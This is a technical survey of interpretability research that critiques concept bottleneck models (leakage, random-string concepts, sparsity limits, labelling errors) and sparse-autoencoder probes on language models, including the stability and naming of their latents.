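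The main experiment uses CUB with only 22 concepts. One model's linear head takes the 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed activations as input. When trained with the extra loss term, this model identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model that used the 22 concepts alone. It detected the concepts about equally well and responded better to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the models' weights, which few others in this debate do. For each species, he listed the five largest weights in each model. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of its five with the independent model, compared with 4.45 for two independent models with different random seeds. Without the extra loss term, the overlap fell to 2.01.

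This is good evidence that a leaky model can rank its named concepts much as a clean one does. The agreement between seeds also makes the many possible weight matrices less of a concern, at least for a list of 22 concepts. But accuracy rose by almost 26 points, which the named concepts can't explain because both models have them. The unnamed activations must matter a great deal even though they rarely reach the top five. There are 500 of them, so small weights can add up, as they did in the dense sentiment classifier of Wong and colleagues, which worked just as well without its five largest weights. Unlike the concept scores, the activations also aren't restricted to values between 0 and 1, so even a small weight on one of them can make a large contribution.

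Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a clean model can't fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete. The first point is fair, but the second confuses the model's decision with the bird's species, which an incomplete list of concepts can't fully account for. If a clean model uses only 22 concepts, their contributions account for its whole score, even in the many cases where it is wrong.

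Another of his experiments shows that a successful correction proves little about whether a neuron's name is accurate. He took an ordinary network, picked 22 neurons in its next-to-last layer, and trained it with the extra loss term but without training those neurons to match the concepts. Accuracy rose when he set the neurons to the true concept values. Without that intervention, they separated birds with a concept from birds without it with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, clearly above chance but well below the trained detectors' 0.94. An intervention tests what the head does with the correct value, but the detector may supply a quite different value in ordinary use.

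The defence thus holds for accuracy, and it partly holds for reading the weights if the extra information has its own unnamed features, because a reader can then add up the named and unnamed contributions separately. If a bird's score for B exceeds its score for A by 3.0 and the named concepts supply 0.5 of that, the explanation can report that the other 2.5 comes from unnamed features. If the same information leaks into the "black wing" score instead, the whole 3.0 may appear as the contribution of black wings.

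## Concepts named by language models, and the test with random words

Concept annotations like those for CUB are expensive, and most image datasets have none. Newer concept bottleneck models (CBMs) therefore take their concepts from a language model or another dataset, which makes it possible to build a CBM for all of ImageNet. However, there are usually no human labels for checking the concept scores.

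### Where the concepts and scores come from

These models start from a frozen image network, the backbone, which turns a photograph into d features z. A projection W_c turns the features into k concept scores g, and a linear head W_F turns those into class scores s:

g = W_c z,  s = W_F g + b

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare the main ways of learning the projection:

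- Post-hoc CBM uses an auxiliary dataset in which people have already labelled concepts, such as Broden. For each concept, it fits a linear classifier that separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it.
- Label-free CBM has the language model GPT-3 list visual features of each class and filters the list. It then trains each score to follow CLIP's similarity between the picture and the concept's name.
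- VLG-CBM also starts from a language model's list. It uses Grounding DINO, a model that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes, to label each concept as present or absent in the training photographs.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) designed the last method, VLG-CBM, to remove concepts that nobody can see in a photograph, such as the "loud music" in Label-free CBM's lists. Both methods fit the head with the elastic-net solver of Wong and colleagues.

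Such a model explains a decision by listing the concepts that contributed most to it. The table shows three of these lists. The first, from Park's *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), explains a photograph of a rose-breasted grosbeak in the style of Label-free CBM, but with human-annotated concepts. "NOT" marks a concept that is less likely in this photograph than in the average one, so its absence supports the species. The other two are from *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), in which Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues replaced the concept names with random strings or with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law.

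| Rank | Bird concepts | Random strings | Roman law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT solid belly pattern | psybxtfoxqxlw | jurisprudentes |
| 2 | NOT solid breast pattern | ukwnyhilecetox | fifth |
| 3 | multi-coloured breast pattern | hboxpfschan | record |
| 4 | NOT all-purpose bill shape | yeoxs | links |
| 5 | white upper tail | mdacdbud | handle |

### Over 85% accuracy with random strings

Tapli and colleagues ran their test on ImageNet100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes. They used a ResNet-50 backbone and 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters. The projection had to learn scores from SAIL, a model that compares images with text as CLIP does. The model with random strings and the model with Roman-law words each classified over 85% of images correctly. The same kind of model reached 87.96% with GPT-3's concepts, and a linear classifier on the backbone's features reached 91.30%.

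SAIL turns any text into a direction in its embedding space, and some pictures lie further along that direction than others. Even the score for a meaningless string like "yeoxs" therefore contains some information about the picture.

Tapli and colleagues explain the high accuracy by the fact that two linear maps in sequence are one linear map:

W_F (W_c z) = (W_F W_c) z = W z

The head can choose its weights so that W is a good classifier of the backbone's features, whatever the concepts are. For example, suppose that a class depends only on the feature z₁, and that the score for "yeoxs" is z₁ + z₂ and the score for "mdacdbud" is z₁ − z₂. A head that gives each string a weight of 0.5 gets

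0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 0.5(z₁ − z₂) = z₁

and classifies perfectly. Its explanation would give the two strings equal weight, although neither means anything.

Random strings give nearly the same accuracy as real concept names, so a model's accuracy is no evidence that it uses the named concepts. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the model "ignores the concept layer entirely", but this doesn't follow for a model with real concept names. A score that follows CLIP's similarity to "feathers" may well detect feathers, and the head may use it for that reason.

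The collapse into one matrix also does not guarantee that the head can recover every classifier. With k scores, W can use at most k directions in the feature space, so recovering every classifier of d features requires at least d independent scores. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 2,500 strings were enough if at least 2,048 of their scores were independent.

The head must also be able to use as many scores as necessary. In the example, suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent with equal variance. A head with only one non-zero weight could then explain just half of the variance in z₁, while a real concept that matched z₁ would explain all of it. A tight limit on non-zero weights should therefore make random concepts much less accurate than meaningful ones. Tapli and colleagues used an elastic-net penalty on the head but report no such limit.

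### A nonlinear encoder

Their own remedy is to replace the projection from features to concept scores with a small nonlinear network, which has two layers and sets negative values to zero between them, so the encoder and head no longer reduce to one matrix. With this encoder, replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, whereas the linear model's accuracy hardly changed.

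However, accuracy with meaningless concepts is still about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. One reason may be that the encoder learns to reproduce SAIL's similarities, which are a linear function of SAIL's embedding of the picture. If it reproduced them perfectly, the head could combine the scores into a linear classifier on SAIL's features instead of ResNet-50's.

The nonlinear step also lowers the model's accuracy with real concepts from 87.96% to 82.27%. Training the head to imitate the linear classifier on the backbone raises it to 85.56%. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that models trained this way still need checking for leakage.

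The paper also proposes a check before training. It converts each picture's 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and computes their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 scores are equal. With SAIL's scores on ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP's scores, GPT-3's concepts and Roman law were practically tied at 4.48. For the bird photographs, CLIP's scores gave a lower, and therefore better, entropy for Roman law (4.42) than for the real bird attributes (4.46). The check therefore depends heavily on the model that supplies the scores, and it is unreliable with CLIP, which Label-free CBM uses.

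### Limiting the number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues had already proposed a limit on non-zero weights. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[(W_F)ᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

C is the number of classes, and the bracket is 1 for a non-zero weight and 0 otherwise. To reach an NEC of 5, they choose the fitted model with the closest number of non-zero weights and then remove the smallest weights. Some classes can have more than five concepts and others fewer.

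They motivate the measure with a theorem about random projections. Suppose someone wants to reproduce a linear classifier with weights w on d features, using only k random combinations of those features. If the entries of W_c come from a standard normal distribution, the average squared error of the best reproduction satisfies

E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features along any direction. The factor 1 − k/d appears because k random directions capture, on average, a fraction k/d of the squared length of w. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 remove the error completely.

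In the theorem, k is the total number of concepts and the head can use them all, whereas NEC limits the number of non-zero weights per class. With 200 bird species and an NEC of 5, a head has 1,000 non-zero weights, so it could still use each of 512 random concepts for at least one species. Only an experiment can show how much a limit of five per class restricts random concepts. The table gives accuracies in per cent at an NEC of 5.

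| Dataset | Backbone | Random projection | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

In most rows, the limit separates real concepts from random ones, as expected, but it has to be tight. Srivastava and colleagues also report average accuracy over six limits from 5 to 30. For ImageNet with ResNet-50, the averages without the result at 5 are about 66% for random projections, 69% for Label-free CBM and 74% for VLG-CBM. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares methods at an NEC of about 30, where accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

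The last row is an exception, because random projections beat Label-free CBM by 15 points even at the tight limit. The backbone probably explains this. According to Tapli and colleagues, the ResNet-18 that researchers usually use for this task has already been trained on CUB. If its features are nearly the same for all photographs of a species, even a random projection gives each species a nearly fixed score, and a few such scores can identify the species. With the CLIP backbone, which has had no such training, random projections reach only 25%.

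#### Why VLG-CBM does well with five concepts

VLG-CBM has the highest accuracy in every row, but this may be partly because its concept labels contain class information. Grounding DINO checks each photograph only for concepts that the language model listed for that photograph's class. If the language model lists "yellow eyebrow" for just one species, only photographs of that species can have a positive label, even if ten other species also have yellow eyebrows. As with CUB's species-wide annotations, a projection can then fit the labels by recognising the species. The random projections had no such advantage. A fairer comparison would give each class its own list of random strings and mark them as present in some of that class's photographs.

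Srivastava and colleagues also show that a short list of concepts can mislead when the model has no limit on the number of weights per class. When they kept only the five largest weights per class on CUB, 49.21% of Label-free CBM's predictions changed, compared with 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which already used an average of five weights per class. As with the neurons in Wong and colleagues' sparse layers, the limit makes the list of reasons complete, even if some of the names are wrong.

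#### Newer ways of counting

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) argues that a low NEC also restricts the vocabulary, since some concepts lose all their weights. It proposes counting the average number of contributions needed to explain a prediction to a chosen level of coverage. At full coverage, this is the same as NEC. At lower levels, a class can have many non-zero weights as long as a few concepts explain most of each prediction. This measure is closer to how people read an explanation, but it allows small contributions from concepts outside the list, so it needs its own comparison with random concepts.

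*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps NEC but estimates the accuracy at exactly 5, 10 or 20 concepts by interpolating linearly between fitted models, so these estimates may not match the accuracy of any fitted model.

*AnyBottle* (2026) reduces the total number of concepts, the k in the theorem. It matches a black-box model's accuracy on most of six datasets. On three of them, including the ten-class Imagenette, it reaches 90% of its own full accuracy with 27 or fewer concepts. With 512 features, 27 random directions would leave 95% of the theorem's error bound, so random concepts would probably do badly under such a limit. But a linear classifier for ten classes needs only nine well-chosen directions, because only the differences between class scores matter. A small number of concepts therefore does not rule out learned directions with the wrong names.

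### Checking the projection directly

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that random projections can need fewer concepts than the theorem suggests. If a backbone's features vary along only m independent directions, m random projections are almost certain to be enough to reconstruct all the features exactly. For example, 100 random scores would be enough for 2,048 features that varied along only 100 directions. If the features instead lie on a curved surface with m dimensions, the number of projections needed to preserve its shape grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d.

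They therefore test whether each concept score matches its name, using artificial pictures from the Elements dataset. Each picture shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, and the task has 36 classes. The rule that turns concepts into classes is known, so they can compare a head that learns its weights from the data with one that applies the correct rule to the same scores. If the scores match their names, both heads should be accurate.

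| How the projection learned its concepts | Concepts correct (%) | Learned head (%) | Correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pictures of several objects that all have the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Pictures of several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task pictures, a quarter of the labels flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
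| Label-free CBM, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Label-free CBM, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| VLG-CBM, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned head is almost perfectly accurate in every row because it can adapt to whatever the scores contain. With the correct rule, accuracy ranges from 100% down to 4%, and guessing would give about 3%. You could not tell these projections apart from the learned head's accuracy alone.

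#### Concepts learned from different pictures

The rows with several objects and abstract patterns imitate post-hoc CBM, which learns its concepts from an auxiliary dataset. The projection trained on abstract patterns was 98% correct on such patterns but only 77% on the task pictures. Stripes that fill a whole picture can produce different features from stripes on one small object, even though "striped" means the same in both.

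Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a way to estimate the size of this problem without concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell the auxiliary pictures from the task pictures using the backbone's features. If its error rate is ε, the estimated difference between the datasets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. According to a result from learning theory, a concept's error on the task is at most its error on the auxiliary pictures plus half this difference, plus two terms that the researchers treat as constant or negligible.

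On Elements, the estimate correlated above 0.9 with the actual change in concept error. The correlation was above 0.85 for CUB and Broden, but that comparison had only four pairs of datasets, two of which paired a dataset with itself. The estimate is only indirect evidence about any one concept. For example, two sets of photographs may be easy to tell apart by their backgrounds even though stripes look the same in both.

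#### "Clouds" wherever there is sky

Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM avoid this problem by labelling the task pictures themselves, but the labels can be wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of projections, wrong labels do no harm if their errors are uncorrelated with the backbone's features. For a projection fitted by least squares, the change in its weights is

Σ⁻¹ Cov(z, c̃ − c)

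where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, c̃ the label from the model and c the true one. If the errors c̃ − c are uncorrelated with every feature, the change is zero.

One of their examples of a harmful error is a labelling model that always predicts "sky" and "clouds" together. If half the pictures show sky and 60% of those skies are clear, the "clouds" label is wrong in 30% of all pictures, all of them with clear skies. These errors correlate with any feature that responds to sky, so the projection learns to detect sky under the name "clouds". If the head then gives "clouds" a large weight for "beach", that weight reflects the presence of sky.

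Random errors are much less harmful. If someone flips a quarter of the labels at random, the average label for "clouds" is 0.75 in pictures with clouds and 0.25 in pictures without them. The gap is half as large as with correct labels, but the score still rises with clouds, and a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups. This explains why the projection trained on such labels was 98% correct.

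To detect systematic errors, the researchers measure the size of the labelling errors and their average absolute correlation with the backbone's features. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and they recommend Grounding DINO on this criterion. With the correct rule, however, the order is reversed, with Grounding DINO at 4%, CLIP at 54% and DINOv3 at 78%. Such small differences in correlation are therefore a poor basis for choosing a labelling model.

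Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a detector that rarely reports a concept is usually right. VLG-CBM can therefore get 85% of its concepts right and still fail with the correct rule. Grounding DINO often missed the concepts in these pictures, which the researchers attribute to its training on natural images. The 4% should not be taken as an estimate for photographs, although all three labelling models also made systematic errors on CUB.

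Overlapping concepts also make corrections harder. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of a locker room that a model classified as a server room. Correcting "electrical equipment" alone did not change the prediction. The model classified the room correctly only when the correction extended to "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment".

### Shuffling the concept labels

Even when the concepts are random strings, SAIL or CLIP still gives each image its own scores. In a stricter test, Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so each image had another image's labels. The shuffled labels keep their frequencies and correlations but have no relation to the image or its class. A model that depends on meaningful concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

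When trained on shuffled labels, a CBM that passes only yes-or-no values to its head fell to 1% accuracy, while Label-free CBM reached 65.3%, compared with 64.8% on the correct labels. Label-free CBM's concept layer is a linear projection of frozen features, and a projection fitted to shuffled labels is close to a random one. Its scores probably vary very little, but Label-free CBM rescales each score before fitting the head, which makes small variations as large as any others.

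Label-free CBM normally guards against this by discarding concepts that the projection can't reproduce well. Park had to turn this step off because it would have removed every concept, so the usual procedure would not produce this exact model. The result with random strings shows that the accuracy does not depend on meaningful concepts, but it does not show that the usual concepts are meaningless.

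Park's tests with correct labels are more direct evidence about the usual model. He corrected each concept score by replacing it with the average for training images with the same label. On CIFAR-100, Label-free CBM's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2% after 50 corrections, while the yes-or-no model's rose from 62.0% to 64.0%. On CIFAR-10, Label-free CBM's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. Its head had evidently been using differences between images with the same label, which the averages remove. The "correct" labels came from CLIP, so some corrections may have been wrong.

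### News articles with pictures

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) introduces f-CBM, a model that combines text and images and is designed to prevent leakage during training. Its training loss penalizes information about the class that each concept score contains beyond the concept's label. On news articles in four categories, f-CBM had a leakage of 0.005, compared with 0.388 for a version of Label-free CBM, and its accuracy was slightly lower (97.7% versus 98.1%). On photographs and descriptions of 15 bird species, it had less leakage and higher accuracy (79.3% versus 69.8%).

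The score for "athletic performance" illustrates the penalty's effect. Early in training, it was highest for sports articles, but it also separated articles on food, music and technology from one another. A head could use those differences to recognise food articles, and its explanation would then cite athletic performance. Later in training, the scores for these three categories nearly overlapped.

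f-CBM was also the only model that improved consistently when the researchers replaced its concept scores with the labels. But these labels are themselves similarity scores from CLIP and a text model. If the labels for "athletic performance" actually measured how often an article mentions competition, f-CBM could reproduce them with almost no leakage and still have the wrong name for the concept.

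Moreau and colleagues also report a concept error of 1.806 for Label-free CBM and 0.079 for f-CBM on the news articles. This comparison is unfair because the error measure depends on the scale of the scores, which Label-free CBM's training objective doesn't constrain.

f-CBM replaces the linear readout with a head that learns a curve for each concept and class, so a concept's contribution can level off at high concept scores. The contributions still add up to the class score, but a reader needs the whole curve, instead of a single weight, to see how a concept affects a class.

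### What the head guarantees when the names are wrong

A wrong name can make an explanation such as "the model chose quill because of feathers" false, but it doesn't change any contribution, so the head's arithmetic stays correct. Someone could look at the pictures with the highest scores for "yeoxs" and try to find a better name, as Wong and colleagues did for neurons. That may work for a projection that learned a real pattern under the wrong name. But a random projection mixes all the backbone's features, so its top pictures will probably have no single thing in common.

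Sparsity reduces how many names someone has to check, although it can't show whether the names are right. With an NEC of 5 and ten classes, the head uses at most 50 concepts, and a comparison between two classes involves about ten. Labelling 100 task photographs for each of the ten takes 1,000 yes-or-no judgements, which one person could make in a few hours.

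## Sparse probes on the features of a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without a list of concepts. People or language models name its latents afterward, based on the texts that activate them. A probe is a linear classifier on a network's internal activations. When its inputs are SAE latents and an L1 penalty keeps most of its weights at zero, the probe is a sparse readout, and the latents with the largest weights look like named reasons for its output.

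In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built such probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some tasks are about facts, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are about the text itself, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page.

### From a text to 16 weights

Most of the experiments use Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and a set of SAEs that Google had already trained on it. The recipe has four steps:

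1. Run the model on each text and record its activations at the last token in layer 20. By then the model has read the whole text.
2. Pass these activations through the SAE's encoder, which gives a value for each of about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. Nearly all the values are zero.
3. For each latent, take its average over the training texts with the label and its average over those without. Keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest absolute difference.
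4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those latents, and choose the strength of the penalty on validation data.

The third step affects how the weights can be read. A pure suppressor has the same average in both classes, so it ranks at the bottom however useful it would be. The preselection therefore prevents one misreading of the weights, but it also reduces accuracy, as a strict limit on the number of features does.

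It doesn't prevent the others. A latent with a modest difference between the classes can still be selected, and if it correlates with stronger latents, the regression can give it a weight with the opposite sign to that difference. Step 3 already computes the differences needed to check for this.

The ranking in step 3 also depends on each latent's scale. A latent that averages 20 in one class and 18 in the other ranks above one that averages 1 and 0, even if the second separates the classes perfectly. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) follows nearly the same procedure but standardises the latents first. It then ranks them by absolute weight and treats the top ones as candidates for further study.

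### Accuracy on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the SAE probes with five ordinary methods that use the model's activations directly, including logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network. To test whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other five, they picked the method with the best validation AUC (area under the ROC curve) for each dataset, first from the five alone and then with SAE probes included. They then compared the AUCs of the two choices on test data.

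With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe scored highest on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered average test AUC. Extra options can lower test AUC because a method sometimes scores highest on validation data by luck, but a direct comparison of the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe led to the same conclusion.

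Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes on poor data, where features that match human concepts might help more. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and they flipped up to half of the labels at random. SAE probes brought no average gain at any of these settings, and the results on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, were similar. A fourth test used texts unlike the training data, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Ordinary logistic regression transferred better than the SAE probe.

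An earlier report had found a small advantage for SAE probes using each latent's highest value across all the tokens of a text, not only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used all the tokens, through a learned weighting.

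None of this shows that an SAE probe's weights are misleading. A dense probe can be more accurate and still have thousands of weights that nobody can interpret, and part of its accuracy may come from learning flaws in the data. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent that responds to ungrammatical text predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.76. Many of the sentences on which its predictions differed from the labels were in fact ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from a quarter of the labels. Dense logistic regression had the most freedom to fit the labels, and it also picked up the most labeling errors. On sentences with wrong labels, it did worse than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which did worse than the single latent.

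If a dense probe predicts the label better from the same activations, those activations contain information about the label that the chosen latents lack. On almost every dataset, accuracy also kept rising as the probe received more latents. So a list of 16 latents can correctly explain the probe's prediction and still leave out some of what the language model has encoded about the label.

### Removing latents because of their names

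Because SAE latents can be named, researchers can run an experiment that would be impossible with a dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which the SAE probe transferred badly and, for each, kept the eight latents whose activations differed most between the classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent from the texts that activate it. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to rank latents lower if they would fail on the changed texts. If some latents reflected accidental patterns in the training data, a probe without them should transfer better.

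Pruning from eight latents to the top one raised AUC on two tasks, by 0.024 for recognising the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for deciding whether a sentence answers a question. For the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, the main text reports that AUC "increases" by 0.077. This is almost certainly an error for "decreases", because the conclusion in the same passage is that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix lists it as the case where pruning failed.

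The table shows four of the eight latents for "living room". The changed texts were in French.

| Description | Rank by o1 | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Locations, particularly indoor spaces | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Computer systems, engineering and scientific analysis | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Materials and equipment in scientific experiments | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

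Pruning is meant to remove latents like the one for computer systems, which looked excellent in English but was useless in French. However, the lowest-ranked latent transferred best of all. Either its description is wrong or it detects some accidental property of the French texts, and Kantamneni and colleagues did not determine which.

The gains are also small compared with the drop from 1.00 to 0.64 in the first row. To explain it, the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages and measured the first latent's response to each. It responded most to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The description "mentions of living rooms" fit all the English data but was still too broad. In this case, the loss of accuracy revealed that the description had left out the latent's dependence on language.

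Other descriptions were wrong even for the training data. The best single latent for recognising places in Italy, with an AUC of 0.989, had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". A latent with a label about mathematical and programming notation separated each of three categories of news article from the rest with an AUC of about 0.99. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this to the length of the texts.

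One latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, mainly by responding to full stops. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A large weight on this latent would accurately reflect the dataset and help anyone looking for its flaws. A dense probe would also have exposed this flaw. When the researchers ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation.

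### Whether the same latents come back

A probe's weights refer to the latents of one particular SAE. If another training run of the SAE produces different latents, the explanation drawn from the probe will change even when the language model, the texts and the labels stay the same.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often this happens on Pythia-70m, a small language model. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents from three random starting points, using the same data in the same order. When an SAE reconstructs the model's activations, it adds each latent's direction in activation space in proportion to the latent's value. They called a latent stable if both of the other runs had a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The table shows the results after one billion tokens of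 training, for SAEs that allow different numbers of active latents per token.

| Active latents per token | Latents in regular use | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

The figure in the last row is so low partly because most latents hardly ever activate, but even among those that activate regularly, only about 16% are stable. In the first row, if a probe used 16 latents of average stability, about ten of them would recur in both other runs.

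Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents gave more accurate probes, so they used the ones with the most. If the pattern on Pythia carries over to Gemma, which has a different type of SAE, this choice improves prediction but makes the list of reasons harder to reproduce. An analyst can estimate which latents are likely to be unstable without training more SAEs. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single run, with an AUC of about 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction is to its nearest neighbours. Contrary to their expectation, latents with closer neighbours were more stable.

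Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to study the latents that don't recur across training runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. But taken together, the unstable latents of different runs covered nearly the same subspace of activation space, though they divided it up differently.

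A simplified example shows what this does to a probe. Suppose a label depends on one direction, u₁, in a plane that every run finds. The first SAE has latents along u₁ and u₂. The second has latents along v₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2. Since

u₁ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 ≈ 0.71v₁ + 0.71v₂

the probe on the first SAE needs one latent with a weight of 1, and the probe on the second needs two with weights of 0.71. (This ignores the thresholds that set small latent values to zero.) Both probes give the same answers, but one has a single reason and the other has two, perhaps with unrelated names. In the earlier example of two near-copies of a gene, the alternatives were at least columns of the same dataset. Here v₁ does not exist for someone who has only the first SAE.

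The size of the dictionary has a similar effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a small SAE with separate latents for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one with a latent for each of the nine combinations. The larger SAE needs only one active latent for a blue square, so sparsity pressure favours it. A probe for "blue" would need one weight on the small SAE and three on the large one. The paper also reports such compounds in real SAEs, including an "Einstein" latent that breaks down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference to probe accuracy, so accuracy can't show which list is right.

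Probe accuracy also does not show whether an SAE has been trained enough to produce repeatable latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% did after 50 million. Yet single-latent probes were about as accurate at 5 million tokens as at 500 million.

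### Testing latents against artificial copies

Among tens of thousands of latents, some will seem to predict any label by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tried to limit such false discoveries with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, generated without looking at the labels, that has the same correlations with the other features as the original does. Shuffling a feature's values, as in the riboflavin experiment, would destroy those correlations.

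Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, with positive or negative labels, and the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M. He added a knockoff for each latent and fitted one L1 logistic regression to all 1,024 columns. Each latent's score is the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many irrelevant latents have large positive ones. The method selects the latents that score at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

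(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This gave a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 latents, so at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and three quarters do not. The test doesn't support the claim about the three quarters, because it only measures whether a latent adds anything to the other 511. Two identical latents would both count as irrelevant even if each predicted sentiment well. A suppressor would count as a discovery because it does add something, although it is the kind of feature that the preselection of Kantamneni and colleagues excludes. Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative scores as signs of misleading latents, but the method treats such scores as noise and uses them to estimate how much noise there is.

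The share of false discoveries among these 129 may also exceed 10%, because the 10% limit applies to the average share over many repetitions. The limit also requires knockoffs that follow the true joint distribution of the latents, but Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents were normally distributed. The latent with the third-highest score is active on about 5% of the sentences and zero on the rest, so its distribution is far from normal.

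### Latents for "reasoning"

A latent can pass a test for false discoveries and still be mislabelled. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined latents that seem to detect reasoning. Earlier studies had found such latents by comparing activations on worked solutions with those on ordinary text, much as a probe's preselection compares two classes. Ma and colleagues did the same for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and took the 100 latents with the largest standardised difference in each.

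They suspected that many of these latents respond to words that tend to accompany reasoning, such as "wait". A numerical example illustrates their theory of why sparsity would favour such words. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue of size 1 from the word, and variable content, also of total size about 1, spread over 100 directions with a typical value of 0.1 in each. An L1 penalty that moves every value 0.2 towards zero leaves the cue at 0.8, but sets about 95% of the other values to zero and keeps only about 1% of their combined squared size.

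To test this, they inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into text without any reasoning. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active. For 248 of the remaining latents, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the latent detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts with the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning of a strongly activating text. It found such counterexamples for all 248 latents and judged that none of these latents was a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or "We are given".

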